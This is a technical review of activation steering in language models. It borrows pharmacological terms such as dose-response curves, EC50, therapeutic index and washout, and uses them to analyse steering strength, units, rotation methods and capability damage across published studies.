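# Dose, timing and decay schedules in activation steering of language models

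## How activation steering works, and the pharmacological terms applied to it

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from each input. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. Usually the operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the activations. In an early demonstration, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built a vector from the words "Love" and "Hate" and added it while a model completed the phrase "I hate you because". The vector changed the model's continuation from "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

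Adding a very small steering vector leaves the output unchanged, and adding a very large one turns it into repetition or nonsense. The operator has to decide how much to add, when to start and stop, and whether to fade the vector out. Doctors make similar decisions about drugs, and pharmacology has established terms for them.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, divides their operation into five steps. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers long in Llama 2 7B Chat, a common subject of steering experiments) and adds information about the token's position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the same model. After the last layer, the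 model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits y into probabilities:

p(z) = exp(y_z) / Σ exp(y_z′), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Finally, the software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution, and appends it to the text. It then starts the next round, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

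The layers do not replace a token's vector; they add to it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write one layer as two additions:

h_mid = h + ATTN(LN(h))

h_next = h_mid + FFN(LN(h_mid))

Here h is the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer takes in and adds to. ATTN is the attention module, FFN is a small network that works on each token separately, and LN is a normalisation that rescales its input to a standard size. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector inserted at one layer carries through to the last, along with whatever the later layers add in response. Because of the rescaling, a very large insertion reduces the rest of the stream's share of the later layers' inputs instead of making those inputs very large.

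Attention is the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. Information flows only forward in the text, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The software stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

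Steering can still affect a model's output after it has been turned off, partly because of the key-value cache. If an operator steers one token at layer 13, that token's keys and values in every later layer are computed from the altered residual stream and stay in the cache, where later tokens attend to them. The text generated under steering also stays in the context.

### Building a steering vector and adding it

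A steering vector comes from contrasting examples. Activation Addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, needs only a single pair of prompts and subtracts the activations of one from those of the other. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end: one letter matches the behaviour in question, such as sycophancy, and the other matches its opposite. They recorded the residual stream at the answer letter and averaged the differences over N pairs:

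v = (1/N) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

A difference-of-means vector is the mean activation on the positive examples minus the mean on the negative ones. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the subject of the question. Details of the method vary. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for example, collected 500 generated texts that exhibit a concept such as joy and 500 that do not, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each text before subtracting. No version requires training, and Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

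Steering then consists of one line, at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets how far the residual stream moves along v. A positive coefficient pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes away from it. With the token position t included, the equation becomes h′(t) = h(t) + α(t)v, for every t from the first steered token to the last. The operator chooses the direction v, the layer, the coefficient, the start, the stop, and any change in the coefficient over time. Dose, timing and decay concern the last four of these choices. Direction and layer are relevant here only where they affect those four.

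Basic conventions differ between laboratories. Activation Addition adds its vector near the beginning of the prompt, Contrastive Activation Addition at every position after the prompt, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues at every position of the input. Coefficients are also not directly comparable between papers, because the vectors differ in length and the activations in size. The relative dose, which is the size of αv divided by the typical size of h, provides a common scale.

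For some time, researchers chose the coefficient by trial and error. Work before 2023 mostly used gradient descent to find a new intervention for each text or target. Activation Addition was attractive because it produced the vector without such a search, though researchers still had to search for a suitable strength. A later version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* describes a "simple grid search", usually over coefficients from 3 to 20. In a paper first released in December 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024, Panickssery and colleagues tried a wide range of multipliers, found that the larger ones degraded the text, and kept to a narrower range. Several groups plotted effects against strength in 2024, but most analyses focused on strength and duration came in 2025 and 2026. In 2026, Taimeskhanov and colleagues wrote that the choice of strength "remains largely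 heuristic".

### Measures of damage

Steering towards one behaviour can disturb abilities that the operator didn't mean to change. The most familiar measure of this capability damage is benchmark accuracy, usually on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each subject and compared the average probability of the correct answer with and without steering. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (picking the plausible continuation of a scene), and counted losses in percentage points of accuracy. These tests require almost no writing, so they can fail to detect damage in a model that still picks the right letter but can no longer write a coherent paragraph. Raj also used GSM8K, which consists of mathematics problems that the model has to work through in writing.

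Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts a text of T tokens:

H = −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e^H, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens. Researchers use the measure in two ways. Taimeskhanov and colleagues ran the steered model over a million tokens of ordinary web text, where a rise in perplexity means that the model has become worse at predicting language. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the steered model writes a reply and the unsteered model scores its first 50 tokens, so a rise means that the original model would have been less likely to write that text.

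The reversed arrangement can miss repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and can score well. A shift in perplexity does not always mean damage, either. When Turner and colleagues steered a model towards weddings, its perplexity fell on sentences about weddings and stayed about the same on others, as intended.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole next-token distribution before steering, p, with the distribution after it, q:

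KL(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log(p(z)/q(z))

It is zero when the two are identical, and it detects shifts that leave the top answer unchanged, but it does not distinguish improvement from harm. Raj computed it on prompts about behaviours other than the steered one, where the operator wants no change.

The remaining measure is judged coherence, in which a second language model rates the output. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the judge gave high scores at low steering strengths and very low scores once the text became repetitive or nonsensical. Such text shows degeneration, as does text that no longer depends on the prompt. A judge is convenient for long answers, but its ratings need checking against human ones. Raj used a judge to rate behaviour in open-ended answers but did not make that comparison.

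These measures can give different results for the same method, so a claim that steering did no damage applies only to the test used. In the later text of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Activation Addition had a negligible effect on factual completions unrelated to the vector. But in a detoxification test on material from the forum /pol/, it raised the perplexity of the model's continuations from 19.3 to 48.0.

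### The pharmacological terms

A dose-response curve plots an effect against a dose. Metoprolol, a common beta-blocker, can illustrate most of the terms that go with it. The drug blocks beta-1 receptors in the heart and so lowers the heart rate during exercise. An older label for the drug, *Toprol PI* (2003), puts the largest possible reduction at about 30%. According to the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2023), the label on file with the US drug regulator, the drug reaches 30% of its maximal effect at a blood concentration of 30 nanomoles per litre (nmol/L) and 80% at 540. The curve climbs quickly and then flattens. The standard formula for this shape is

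E = E_max · Cⁿ / (EC50ⁿ + Cⁿ)

where C is the concentration, E_max the maximal effect and n the steepness. EC50 is the concentration that gives half of the maximal effect. A curve of this form through metoprolol's two points has an EC50 of about 90 nmol/L, so a sixfold increase from there buys only the step from 50% to 80%.

When the horizontal axis shows dose rather than concentration, the same point is called the ED50. For a tablet, dose and concentration differ greatly because the drug must be absorbed and pass through the liver before it reaches the heart. In activation steering, the operator sets the change directly where it acts.

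Potency and efficacy are separate properties. The University of Edinburgh's teaching pages on pharmacology (2025) define potency as the amount of a drug needed to produce a given response, and efficacy as the extent of the response when the drug occupies every available receptor. In *Dose-Response Relationships*, Farinde (2025) compares two hypothetical drugs, Y and Z. Y works at lower doses, but no dose of Y can match Z's maximum effect. A low EC50 is therefore not evidence of a large maximum effect.

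Harmful effects have their own dose-response curve, usually at higher doses. The therapeutic index measures the distance between the beneficial and harmful curves. StatPearls' *ED50* (2024), an entry in a medical reference work, defines it as TD50/ED50, where TD50 is the dose that is toxic to half of the population. In the Edinburgh example, the beneficial curve has its midpoint at 0.1 and the harmful curve at 10, so the index is 100. For warfarin and digoxin, it is below 10. Farinde instead divides the minimum toxic concentration by the median effective concentration, so a reported index needs its definition. For metoprolol, the curves overlap. Above 300 nmol/L, the drug also increasingly blocks beta-2 receptors in the airways, while its effect on the heart is still rising.

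The other terms concern time. StatPearls' *Elimination Half-Life of Drugs* (2025) defines half-life as the time it takes for a drug's concentration in the body to fall by half. Metoprolol's half-life is 3 to 7 hours, so about 3% remains after five half-lives, or 15 to 35 hours. Tapering means lowering the dose in steps before stopping. Metoprolol's FDA label advises tapering over one to two weeks, because sudden withdrawal of some beta-blockers has made chest pain worse. Washout is the period after an intervention ends during which its effect disappears. The US Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets standards for medicines, describes its use in crossover trials, where each subject takes two products in turn, with a gap long enough to clear the first before the second begins.

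Steering researchers already use some pharmacological terms. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), for instance, sorts five behaviours by "dose-response" pattern and finds a "therapeutic window" for two of them, a range of coefficients between those too weak to matter and those at which the output collapses. The terms apply to steering as follows.

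| Term | Counterpart in activation steering |
|---|---|
| Dose | The size of the addition αv at one token |
| EC50 | The dose that gives half of the maximal change in the target behaviour |
| Potency | How small a dose achieves a given change |
| Efficacy | The largest change that any dose achieves |
| Therapeutic index | A dose that causes a stated amount of capability damage, divided by a dose that achieves a stated target effect |
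| Half-life | The number of tokens in which a leftover effect falls by half after steering stops |
| Tapering | A decay schedule, which lowers α as generation proceeds |
| Washout | The stretch of tokens after steering stops in which its effect disappears |

The time-related terms fit least well. A drug leaves the body gradually, whereas the operator can set the steering coefficient α to zero from one token to the next. Any effect that remains must come from the key-value cache and the text already generated.

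### Graded and quantal curves

A graded curve shows how strongly one subject responds as the dose rises, for example how far a patient's heart rate falls. A quantal curve shows the share of a population that has a fixed response at each dose, such as a heart rate below a chosen limit. StatPearls summarizes the difference as "How much?" versus "Yes or no?" According to Deranged Physiology's *Therapeutic index, ED50, TD50 and LD50*, the ED50 on a graded curve is the dose that gives half of the maximal effect, while on a quantal curve it is the dose at which half of the individuals respond.

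In steering, prompts correspond to the population. The probability that a model gives the sycophantic answer to one particular question, plotted against α, is a graded curve. The share of questions on which it gives that answer, plotted the same way, is a quantal curve. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) fits an EC50 to a yes-or-no response over about 200 prompts. The comparison with a population is loose because a researcher chooses the prompts, and a different set may have a different EC50.

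Many published curves mix features of graded and quantal curves. Raj averages the probability of the matching answer over all the questions in a set, so the result is the mean of many graded curves. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had a judge mark each one yes or no, so their curves reflect both differences between prompts and random variation among completions of the same prompt.

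The meaning of a midpoint depends on the type of curve. A smooth average can arise from prompts that each switch abruptly at their own threshold. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, replies tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. At the strength where the average score reached 30 out of 100, some replies were good, others were useless, and few would have scored 30 individually. Likewise, at the EC50 of a quantal curve, half of the prompts respond. Lowering the coefficient reduces the number of prompts that respond but does not necessarily make any single response milder.

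## Units for the strength of an intervention

Most steering papers report the dose as the raw coefficient α. A coefficient of 2 means different things in different models, because steering vectors and activations both vary in length.

The norm, or length, of activation vectors tends to grow with depth because each layer adds to the residual stream. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, attribute much of the difficulty of tuning coefficients to this growth. Steering vectors also differ in norm between behaviours and between layers of one model, and differences between architectures can be even larger. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, built directions for 17 disease categories from hospital discharge notes. The contrast between one category and the rest had a median norm of 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 37-fold difference.

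Researchers also rescale their vectors differently before multiplying them, so the strengths in published sweeps are not directly comparable. Raj gives all the vectors in a layer the same average norm and sweeps α from −2 to 2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scale each vector to a norm of 1 and try strengths from ±1 to ±100. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly use the unscaled difference of means and try strengths up to 200. With an unscaled difference of means, α = 1 moves an activation by the full average gap between the positive and negative examples, so 200 is an extreme dose. If the vector had a norm of 1, a coefficient of 200 would move the activation by less than the typical gap in Gemma-3-4B-it.

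A single grid of coefficients can miss the useful range of some models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the same grid on eleven models to find the coefficient that most improved the classification of discharge notes. The best value was 3 in one Qwen model and 100, the top of the grid, in all six Gemma models. A higher coefficient might have worked better in those six.

### Relative dose

Raj writes the relative dose as

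η = |α|m / r

The relative dose is η = αm/r, where α is the steering coefficient, m is the norm of the steering vector and r is the mean norm of the unsteered activations at the same layer. If m = 4 and r = 20, then α = 1 gives η = 0.2. In a layer where r = 80, a vector of the same norm needs α = 4 for the same relative dose. Like a drug dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, η adjusts for size but not for differences in sensitivity.

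In Raj's own results, that correction makes doses only partly comparable. Among interventions chosen to keep capability losses small, the rise in the models' prediction error on encyclopedia text followed the relative dose η closely, with a rank correlation of 0.819. But when Raj steered four models at seven depths with η fixed at 0.2, the side effects varied with depth. The vectors shifted behaviours other than their own by an average of about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the models' depth and by between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths.

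A steering vector's effect depends on its direction as well as the layer where it is added. In the pretrained version of Gemma-3-4B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the vector for the correct disease category raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.006, while random vectors of the same norm, added at the same layer, lowered it by 0.035 on average.

Activation norms also vary between tokens, which the mean r does not show. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports norms measured at three-quarters of the depth of seven models. Among generated tokens, the standard deviation was 11% to 21% of the mean in the six instruction-tuned models and 90% in the base model. Among all prompt tokens, it ranged from 100% to 479% of the mean, largely because the first token in Llama and Qwen models often has an enormous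 norm. An average that includes this token overstates r and so understates the dose the other tokens receive. The mean should come from the positions the operator intends to steer.

### A fraction of the model's own contrast

When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved from classification to written diagnoses, they set the dose as a fraction ρ of the model's median contrast norm at the steered layer instead of using raw coefficients. A dose of ρ = 1 moves the activation by one typical contrast between a disease category and the rest. A dose of ρ = 0.55 corresponds to a coefficient of about 10 in Qwen3-8B-Base and about 370 in Gemma-3-4B-it.

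A failed dose illustrates the need for the rule. A strength that steered the Qwen model amounted to only 0.02 of the contrast in Gemma-3-4B-it, where it changed 13 of 1,624 written answers, compared with 12 for a random vector. At ρ = 0.55, steering changed 118 answers and raised the share of correct diagnoses by 1.2 percentage points, although that gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

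This is why the study reports the number of changed answers alongside every effect. Accuracy alone would have shown almost no benefit from the weak dose, and a reader could have concluded that the model doesn't use the disease directions. The count shows that the intervention had barely changed the model's answers. Drug trials face the same problem when patients don't take their tablets, so researchers measure the drug in patients' blood.

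A contrast-based dose makes the distance moved between concepts comparable across models, but it doesn't account for the size of the whole activation, so ρ = 1 may be a small change in one model and a large one in another. A median over 17 categories also doesn't show which of them are far apart. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses a finer unit, based on the difference between each prompt's activations with and without an instruction to express the concept. It limits the steering vector to between 0.1 and 2 times the norm of that difference. This requires a second run of every prompt.

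### Rotation angles

Transformer layers rescale the residual stream before reading it, which discards its norm and keeps its direction. This suggests measuring a dose by how far it turns the activation. Adding a vector both turns and lengthens the activation. For a token whose activation starts at right angles to the steering vector, the tangent of the rotation angle equals η, and the norm grows by a factor of √(1 + η²):

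| Relative dose η | Rotation towards the vector | Increase in norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 11° | 2% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 12% |
| 1 | 45° | 41% |
| 2 | 63° | 124% |

η and the angle are nearly interchangeable at small doses, but as the dose grows, each equal increase in α rotates the activation less and lengthens it more.

Angular Steering, the method of Vu and Nguyen, rotates without lengthening. It works in a plane with two perpendicular axes, b₁ and b₂. The first is a difference-of-means direction for the behaviour, taken from the layer whose direction most resembles those of the other layers. The second comes from the main line along which the directions vary between layers. The method splits the activation h into the part p that lies in the plane and the part outside it. It leaves the outside part alone and points p at a chosen angle θ:

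h′ = h − p + |p|(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Rotating an activation leaves its norm unchanged and uses a single angle between 0° and 360° instead of an unbounded coefficient. An adaptive variant rotates only activations that already point towards the target behaviour.

Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive variant on refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 10° intervals around the circle. They measured ability with tinyBenchmarks, which shortens six standard tests to 100 questions each. In five models, accuracy stayed close to normal around most of the circle. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy dropped at angles from 160° to 280°. With so few questions per test, changes of a few points could be due to chance. Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, while the larger models remained coherent.

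These results do not show that rotation itself protects ability. Vu and Nguyen also rotated activations in the plane that contains the activation and the behaviour direction, which is where ordinary addition acts. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perplexity then reached 33.5 at the worst angle, against 2.7 in their fixed plane and 2.6 without steering. They attribute the damage to unrelated features in the plane. The size of the intervention may also explain it, because the same angle can change an activation by very different amounts in different planes. A half-turn in a plane that contains the whole activation reverses it, which is a relative dose of 2. If only a tenth of the activation's norm lies in the fixed plane, a half-turn there is a relative dose of 0.2.

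An angle on this circle specifies where the activation ends up, so a larger angle does not mean a larger dose. When Vu and Nguyen steered a model between sadness and happiness, its happiness score rose as the angle increased from 0° to about 140°, then fell between 290° and 310°. Each model also has its own plane, so 140° in one model may not be equivalent to 140° in another.

### Separating angle from norm

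Other methods rotate the whole activation. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates it towards a target direction along the shortest path and keeps its norm fixed. The paper reports gains of about 10% over addition-based methods on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Aparin and Gaintseva examined whether keeping the norm fixed is desirable.

Simple classifiers for truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity were almost as accurate when trained on activations rescaled to a norm of 1 as when trained on the full activations. Classifiers trained on the norm alone did little better than chance, so the information about these concepts lies in the direction of the activations.

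Next they expressed the dose as γ, the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the concept direction. A value of 0 means a right angle and 1 means perfect alignment. If a token starts with norm r and cosine c, the coefficient that brings it to γ, for a vector of norm 1, is

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

With r = 20, a token that starts at c = 0 needs α = 11.5 to reach γ = 0.5, while one that starts at c = 0.2 needs α = 7.3. With r = 80, both values of α are four times as large. A fixed coefficient can therefore reach the intended angle on average while individual tokens fall short or overshoot.

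Aparin and Gaintseva then used two methods to bring every token to the same γ: addition with a separate coefficient for each token, and rotation at constant norm. The resulting activations have the same direction and differ only in norm. At high γ, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and lowered MMLU accuracy more. Multiplying the norm of the rotated activations by 1.2 at γ = 0.7 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the effect on the target behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

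Their explanation is that strong steering at a fixed norm leaves less room in the activation for everything else. The arithmetic is consistent with this. If a token's activation starts at right angles to the concept, rotating it to γ = 0.7 shrinks the rest of the activation to 71% of its original size. Increasing the norm by 20% raises that to 86%, and plain addition doesn't shrink it.

One of their comparisons fits this account less well. When they used one coefficient for all tokens and then restored the original norms, the results hardly differed from those of ordinary addition. How much the norm matters may therefore depend on how the method distributes its rotation among tokens. They also tested only one layer per model.

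The work implies that in additive steering, α determines both the angle and the norm of the activation, in proportions that vary from token to token. The interventions in two papers may therefore differ even if their average angle is the same. Reporting both the achieved angle and the ratio of the new norm to the old would distinguish them.

### Disruption of unrelated output

Norms and angles describe what the operator does to the activations. KL divergence can instead measure the dose by how much the model's output changes. Raj computes the divergence on 48 prompts about other behaviours, then searches for the coefficient at which a second direction causes the same divergence to within 10%. The search succeeded in 94.7% of attempts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) also matches directions by KL divergence on off-target material. Both studies use the matching to check whether an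 effect is specific to the steering vector.

This unit makes disruption comparable between directions, which equal norms do not. However, the value depends on the chosen prompts, and next-token probabilities can miss damage that builds up over a long answer.

KL divergence is also nonlinear in α. It is zero without steering and cannot be negative, so at small doses it grows with the square of α, and reducing α by about 30% halves it. At very large doses it levels off and hardly distinguishes one dose from another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the output then approaches a fixed distribution that does not depend on the prompt.

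None of these units includes the number of times the intervention is applied. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added the vector only at the final prompt token in their classification test, but at every generated token for written diagnoses. At η = 0.2, steering one token and steering 300 tokens use the same relative dose, but the total exposure is very different. Multiplying η by the number of tokens would assume that every position contributes equally, but the highest usable coefficient depends on which positions are steered. Exposure also depends on the number of layers, since Angular Steering acts twice in each layer and most additive methods act at a single layer.

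## How the target behaviour changes with strength

As the coefficient increases, the target behaviour rises and levels off in some sweeps, rises and then falls in others, and hardly moves in a few. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the first pattern from a model simple enough to solve exactly. The other two come from factors their model leaves out.

### The simplified model

The model has no attention and no normalisation. It stores one vector h for each context, meaning the text so far, and multiplies that vector by a matrix W to get a logit for every token. Training can set each h freely. The derivation rests on three assumptions:

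- A concept is a set of tokens, no token belongs to two concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token's probability depends on the context only through the context's concept, and the token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other.
- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

The first assumption is the least realistic, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge. Real contexts mix concepts, and a concept such as honesty has no word list of its own. The third assumption is mild in this setting. When they trained the simplified model on data of this kind, its loss reached about 1.3318, and the theoretical minimum is 1.3317.

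The steered logits are W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, so steering adds α times a fixed list of numbers to the logits. The vector v is a difference of means, and the logits of a perfectly trained model are log-probabilities plus a constant. The number that belongs to token z is therefore

M(z) = (mean of log p(z) over the positive contexts) − (mean of log p(z) over the negative contexts)

Under the assumptions, every token of the target concept has a positive M, and every other token has an M of zero or less. Adding αM(z) to a logit multiplies the token's probability by exp(αM(z)), and the softmax then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

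p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

### Most single tokens rise and then fall

An example with three tokens illustrates the formula. Tokens A and B belong to the target concept. A starts with a probability of 0.01 and has M = 3, while B starts at 0.19 and has M = 2. Token C is unrelated to the concept, starts at 0.80 and has M = 0. The log-odds in the last column are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the sum of the probabilities of A and B.

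| α | A | B | C | A and B together | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 5.28 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 7.92 |

B's share rises at first because C's share is large and can shrink. A's share grows faster than B's throughout, and once C's share is almost zero, A's can grow only if B's falls. B's share peaks at about 0.70 when α is about 1.7.

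The derivative of the formula explains why this happens to most tokens:

dp(z)/dα = p(z) (M(z) − M̄)

M̄ is the average M of all the tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its M is above that average. Stronger steering moves more probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises the average. In the example, it is 0.41 without steering, 1.42 at α = 1 and 2.16 at α = 2. B has an M of 2, so it starts to lose probability when the average passes 2.

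The core of Theorem 3.3 is that each token's probability has exactly one peak as α goes from strongly negative to strongly positive, except that tokens with the highest M rise throughout and those with the lowest M fall throughout. Target tokens peak at higher strengths than off-target tokens. Many off-target tokens peak at a negative α, so an operator who tries only positive values sees them decline from the start.

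The theorem implies that strong steering can reduce text quality by concentrating probability on one token. Between α = 2 and α = 4, the target concept in the example gains only five percentage points, but A's share of the concept's probability grows from 28% to 74%. As strength increases, a vector for joy that first favours a range of cheerful words would eventually make a single word nearly certain. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest there is a "sweet spot" before that point, where steering makes the target tokens more likely but still spreads the probability over several of them.

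### The concept as a whole keeps rising

Theorem 3.6 concerns the total probability F of all the tokens in a concept. It is easiest to read in log-odds:

log(F/(1 − F)) = r + ν(α)

The constant r is the concept's log-odds without steering. The function ν starts at zero, and its slope at any α is the average M of the concept's tokens minus the average M of all other tokens, with each token weighted by its probability at that α. For the target concept, the first average is positive and the second is zero or negative, so the slope is always positive and F rises at every strength. Converting the log-odds back into a probability gives a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends.

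"Sigmoid" is a looser description here than it sounds, because any curve that rises from 0 to 1 is a sigmoid of a suitably stretched dose, and ν is such a stretch. The theorem is informative because it limits ν, whose slope can never exceed the difference between the highest and lowest M. In the three-token example, the slope starts at 2.05 and approaches 3, so the log-odds lie close to a straight line and F is close to an exact logistic curve. The line would bend much more for a concept whose tokens had very unequal values of M.

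Very strong steering also suppresses concepts that are not being steered. In this model, a concept's probability goes to zero at both extremes of steering strength if it contains neither a token with the highest M nor one with the lowest. For example, very strong steering towards joy eliminates arithmetic as well as sadness.

### Why the log-odds can be a straight line

When a probability is near 0 or 1, even a large change in log-odds changes it only slightly. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7% and from 95% to only 98%. If each unit of α adds the same amount to the log-odds, the probability will rise slowly at first, then quickly through the middle of its range, and then level off.

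*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) explains why each unit of steering strength might add the same amount to the log-odds that a concept is present. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The log-odds are then w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation h plus a constant. Steering changes h to h + αv, which adds α(w·v) to the log-odds. This amount is proportional to the strength α and does not depend on the prompt.

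They interpret this in Bayesian terms. Steering changes the model's prior belief in a concept, which is its belief before it takes the prompt into account, and examples in the prompt supply evidence. Prior and evidence add up on the log-odds scale:

log(p/(1 − p)) = aα + b + γNˢ

N is the number of examples in the prompt that display the behaviour. The exponent s is below 1, so each further example counts for less. The researchers fit a, b, γ and s to the data. The equation implies that steering and examples can substitute for each other, so the model needs fewer examples to adopt the behaviour when the steering coefficient is positive.

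For a question with only two possible answers, the formula of Taimeskhanov and colleagues gives the same straight line, because the log-odds of "yes" against "no" change by α(M(yes) − M(no)) and both values of M are fixed. The two accounts differ for open-ended text, where many tokens belong to the target concept and their average M rises with the dose.

Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement, and measured the probability of the answer that matched a persona such as psychopathy or narcissism. The matching answer was "yes" for half of the questions. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering coefficient from −10 to 10, and predicted the results for coefficients they had left out of the fit. Across five personas, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The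 figures were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

The evidence strongly supports a straight line in log-odds, but only over part of the range. The main analysis covers coefficients from −3 to 3 for three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. These ranges were chosen because the behaviour changes steadily in one direction within them, so the analysis gives little evidence about where the rise ends. The fits also use averages over many prompts rather than single responses.

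### Fitting a curve to a sweep

Toxicologists who analyse dose-response data have to decide whether to compare only the doses they tested or to fit a curve through them, as Kappenberg, Duda and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance for statistical design and analysis of toxicological dose–response experiments*, point out. A fitted curve yields estimates for doses in between, including the EC50. The usual choice is the four-parameter logistic, which appears in studies as different as *No inflammatory effects after acute inhalation of barium sulfate particles* and *Bioanalytical screening of low levels of dioxins and dioxin-like PCBs*. For a rising curve, one can write it as

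E(α) = c + (d − c) / (1 + (EC50/α)ⁿ)

This is the Hill-type formula that describes metoprolol's effect on heart rate, with a baseline added. Its parameters have the following meanings in steering:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | The lower asymptote: how often the behaviour occurs without steering |
| d | The upper asymptote: the level at which the behaviour saturates. The difference d − c measures efficacy |
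| EC50 | The coefficient at which the behaviour is halfway between c and d. It measures potency |
| n | The steepness of the rise, also called the Hill slope |

The EC50 is the dose at which the behaviour's frequency is halfway between its baseline and its ceiling. That halfway point is 50% when the baseline is 0 and the ceiling is 1, but it can differ otherwise. In the three-token example, the target starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 1, so the halfway point is 0.60, which it reaches at α = 0.86. It reaches 0.50 at a lower dose, α = 0.67.

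This version of the formula works on the logarithm of the dose and cannot handle negative coefficients. For a sweep that runs through zero, a logistic curve in α itself is more suitable:

E(α) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−k(α − α₅₀)))

Here α₅₀ is the midpoint and k the steepness. It is also the form that a straight line in log-odds implies.

Neither form is uniquely correct. Pinto compared the four-parameter logistic with four other curve shapes on five sets of sweeps, using a standard criterion that weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters. The logistic scored best on only one set. *Bioanalytical screening of low levels of dioxins and dioxin-like PCBs* recommends adding a fifth parameter, which lets the two ends of the curve bend differently and improves the fit at low doses.

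The fit also needs enough doses over a suitable range. Pinto required at least five doses, with the largest at least four times the smallest and the midpoint falling between those two. Only one of the 25 earlier pairs of sweeps he checked met this rule.

One of Pinto's sweeps shows the danger of including doses that are too high. A vector for inducing the target behaviour in OLMo-2-7B, which was working as an agent with tools, raised the response to 0.995 at a dose of 30, but only 23% of the outputs were coherent. At a dose of 43, only 2 of 200 outputs remained after Pinto's analysis discarded the incoherent ones, and the response was −0.005 relative to the baseline. Those two outputs gave no usable estimate of the random error, so the software assigned the smallest error it allowed, which gave this point the greatest weight in the fit. The fitted curve therefore fell with dose, although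 the vector increases the behaviour, and its midpoint was 37, a dose that Pinto never ran. He excluded the sweep from his conclusions, even though it had produced his largest positive shift between chat and agent use.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested both theorems on eleven real transformers, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. The others were versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 2 and Mistral. The researchers built steering vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics.

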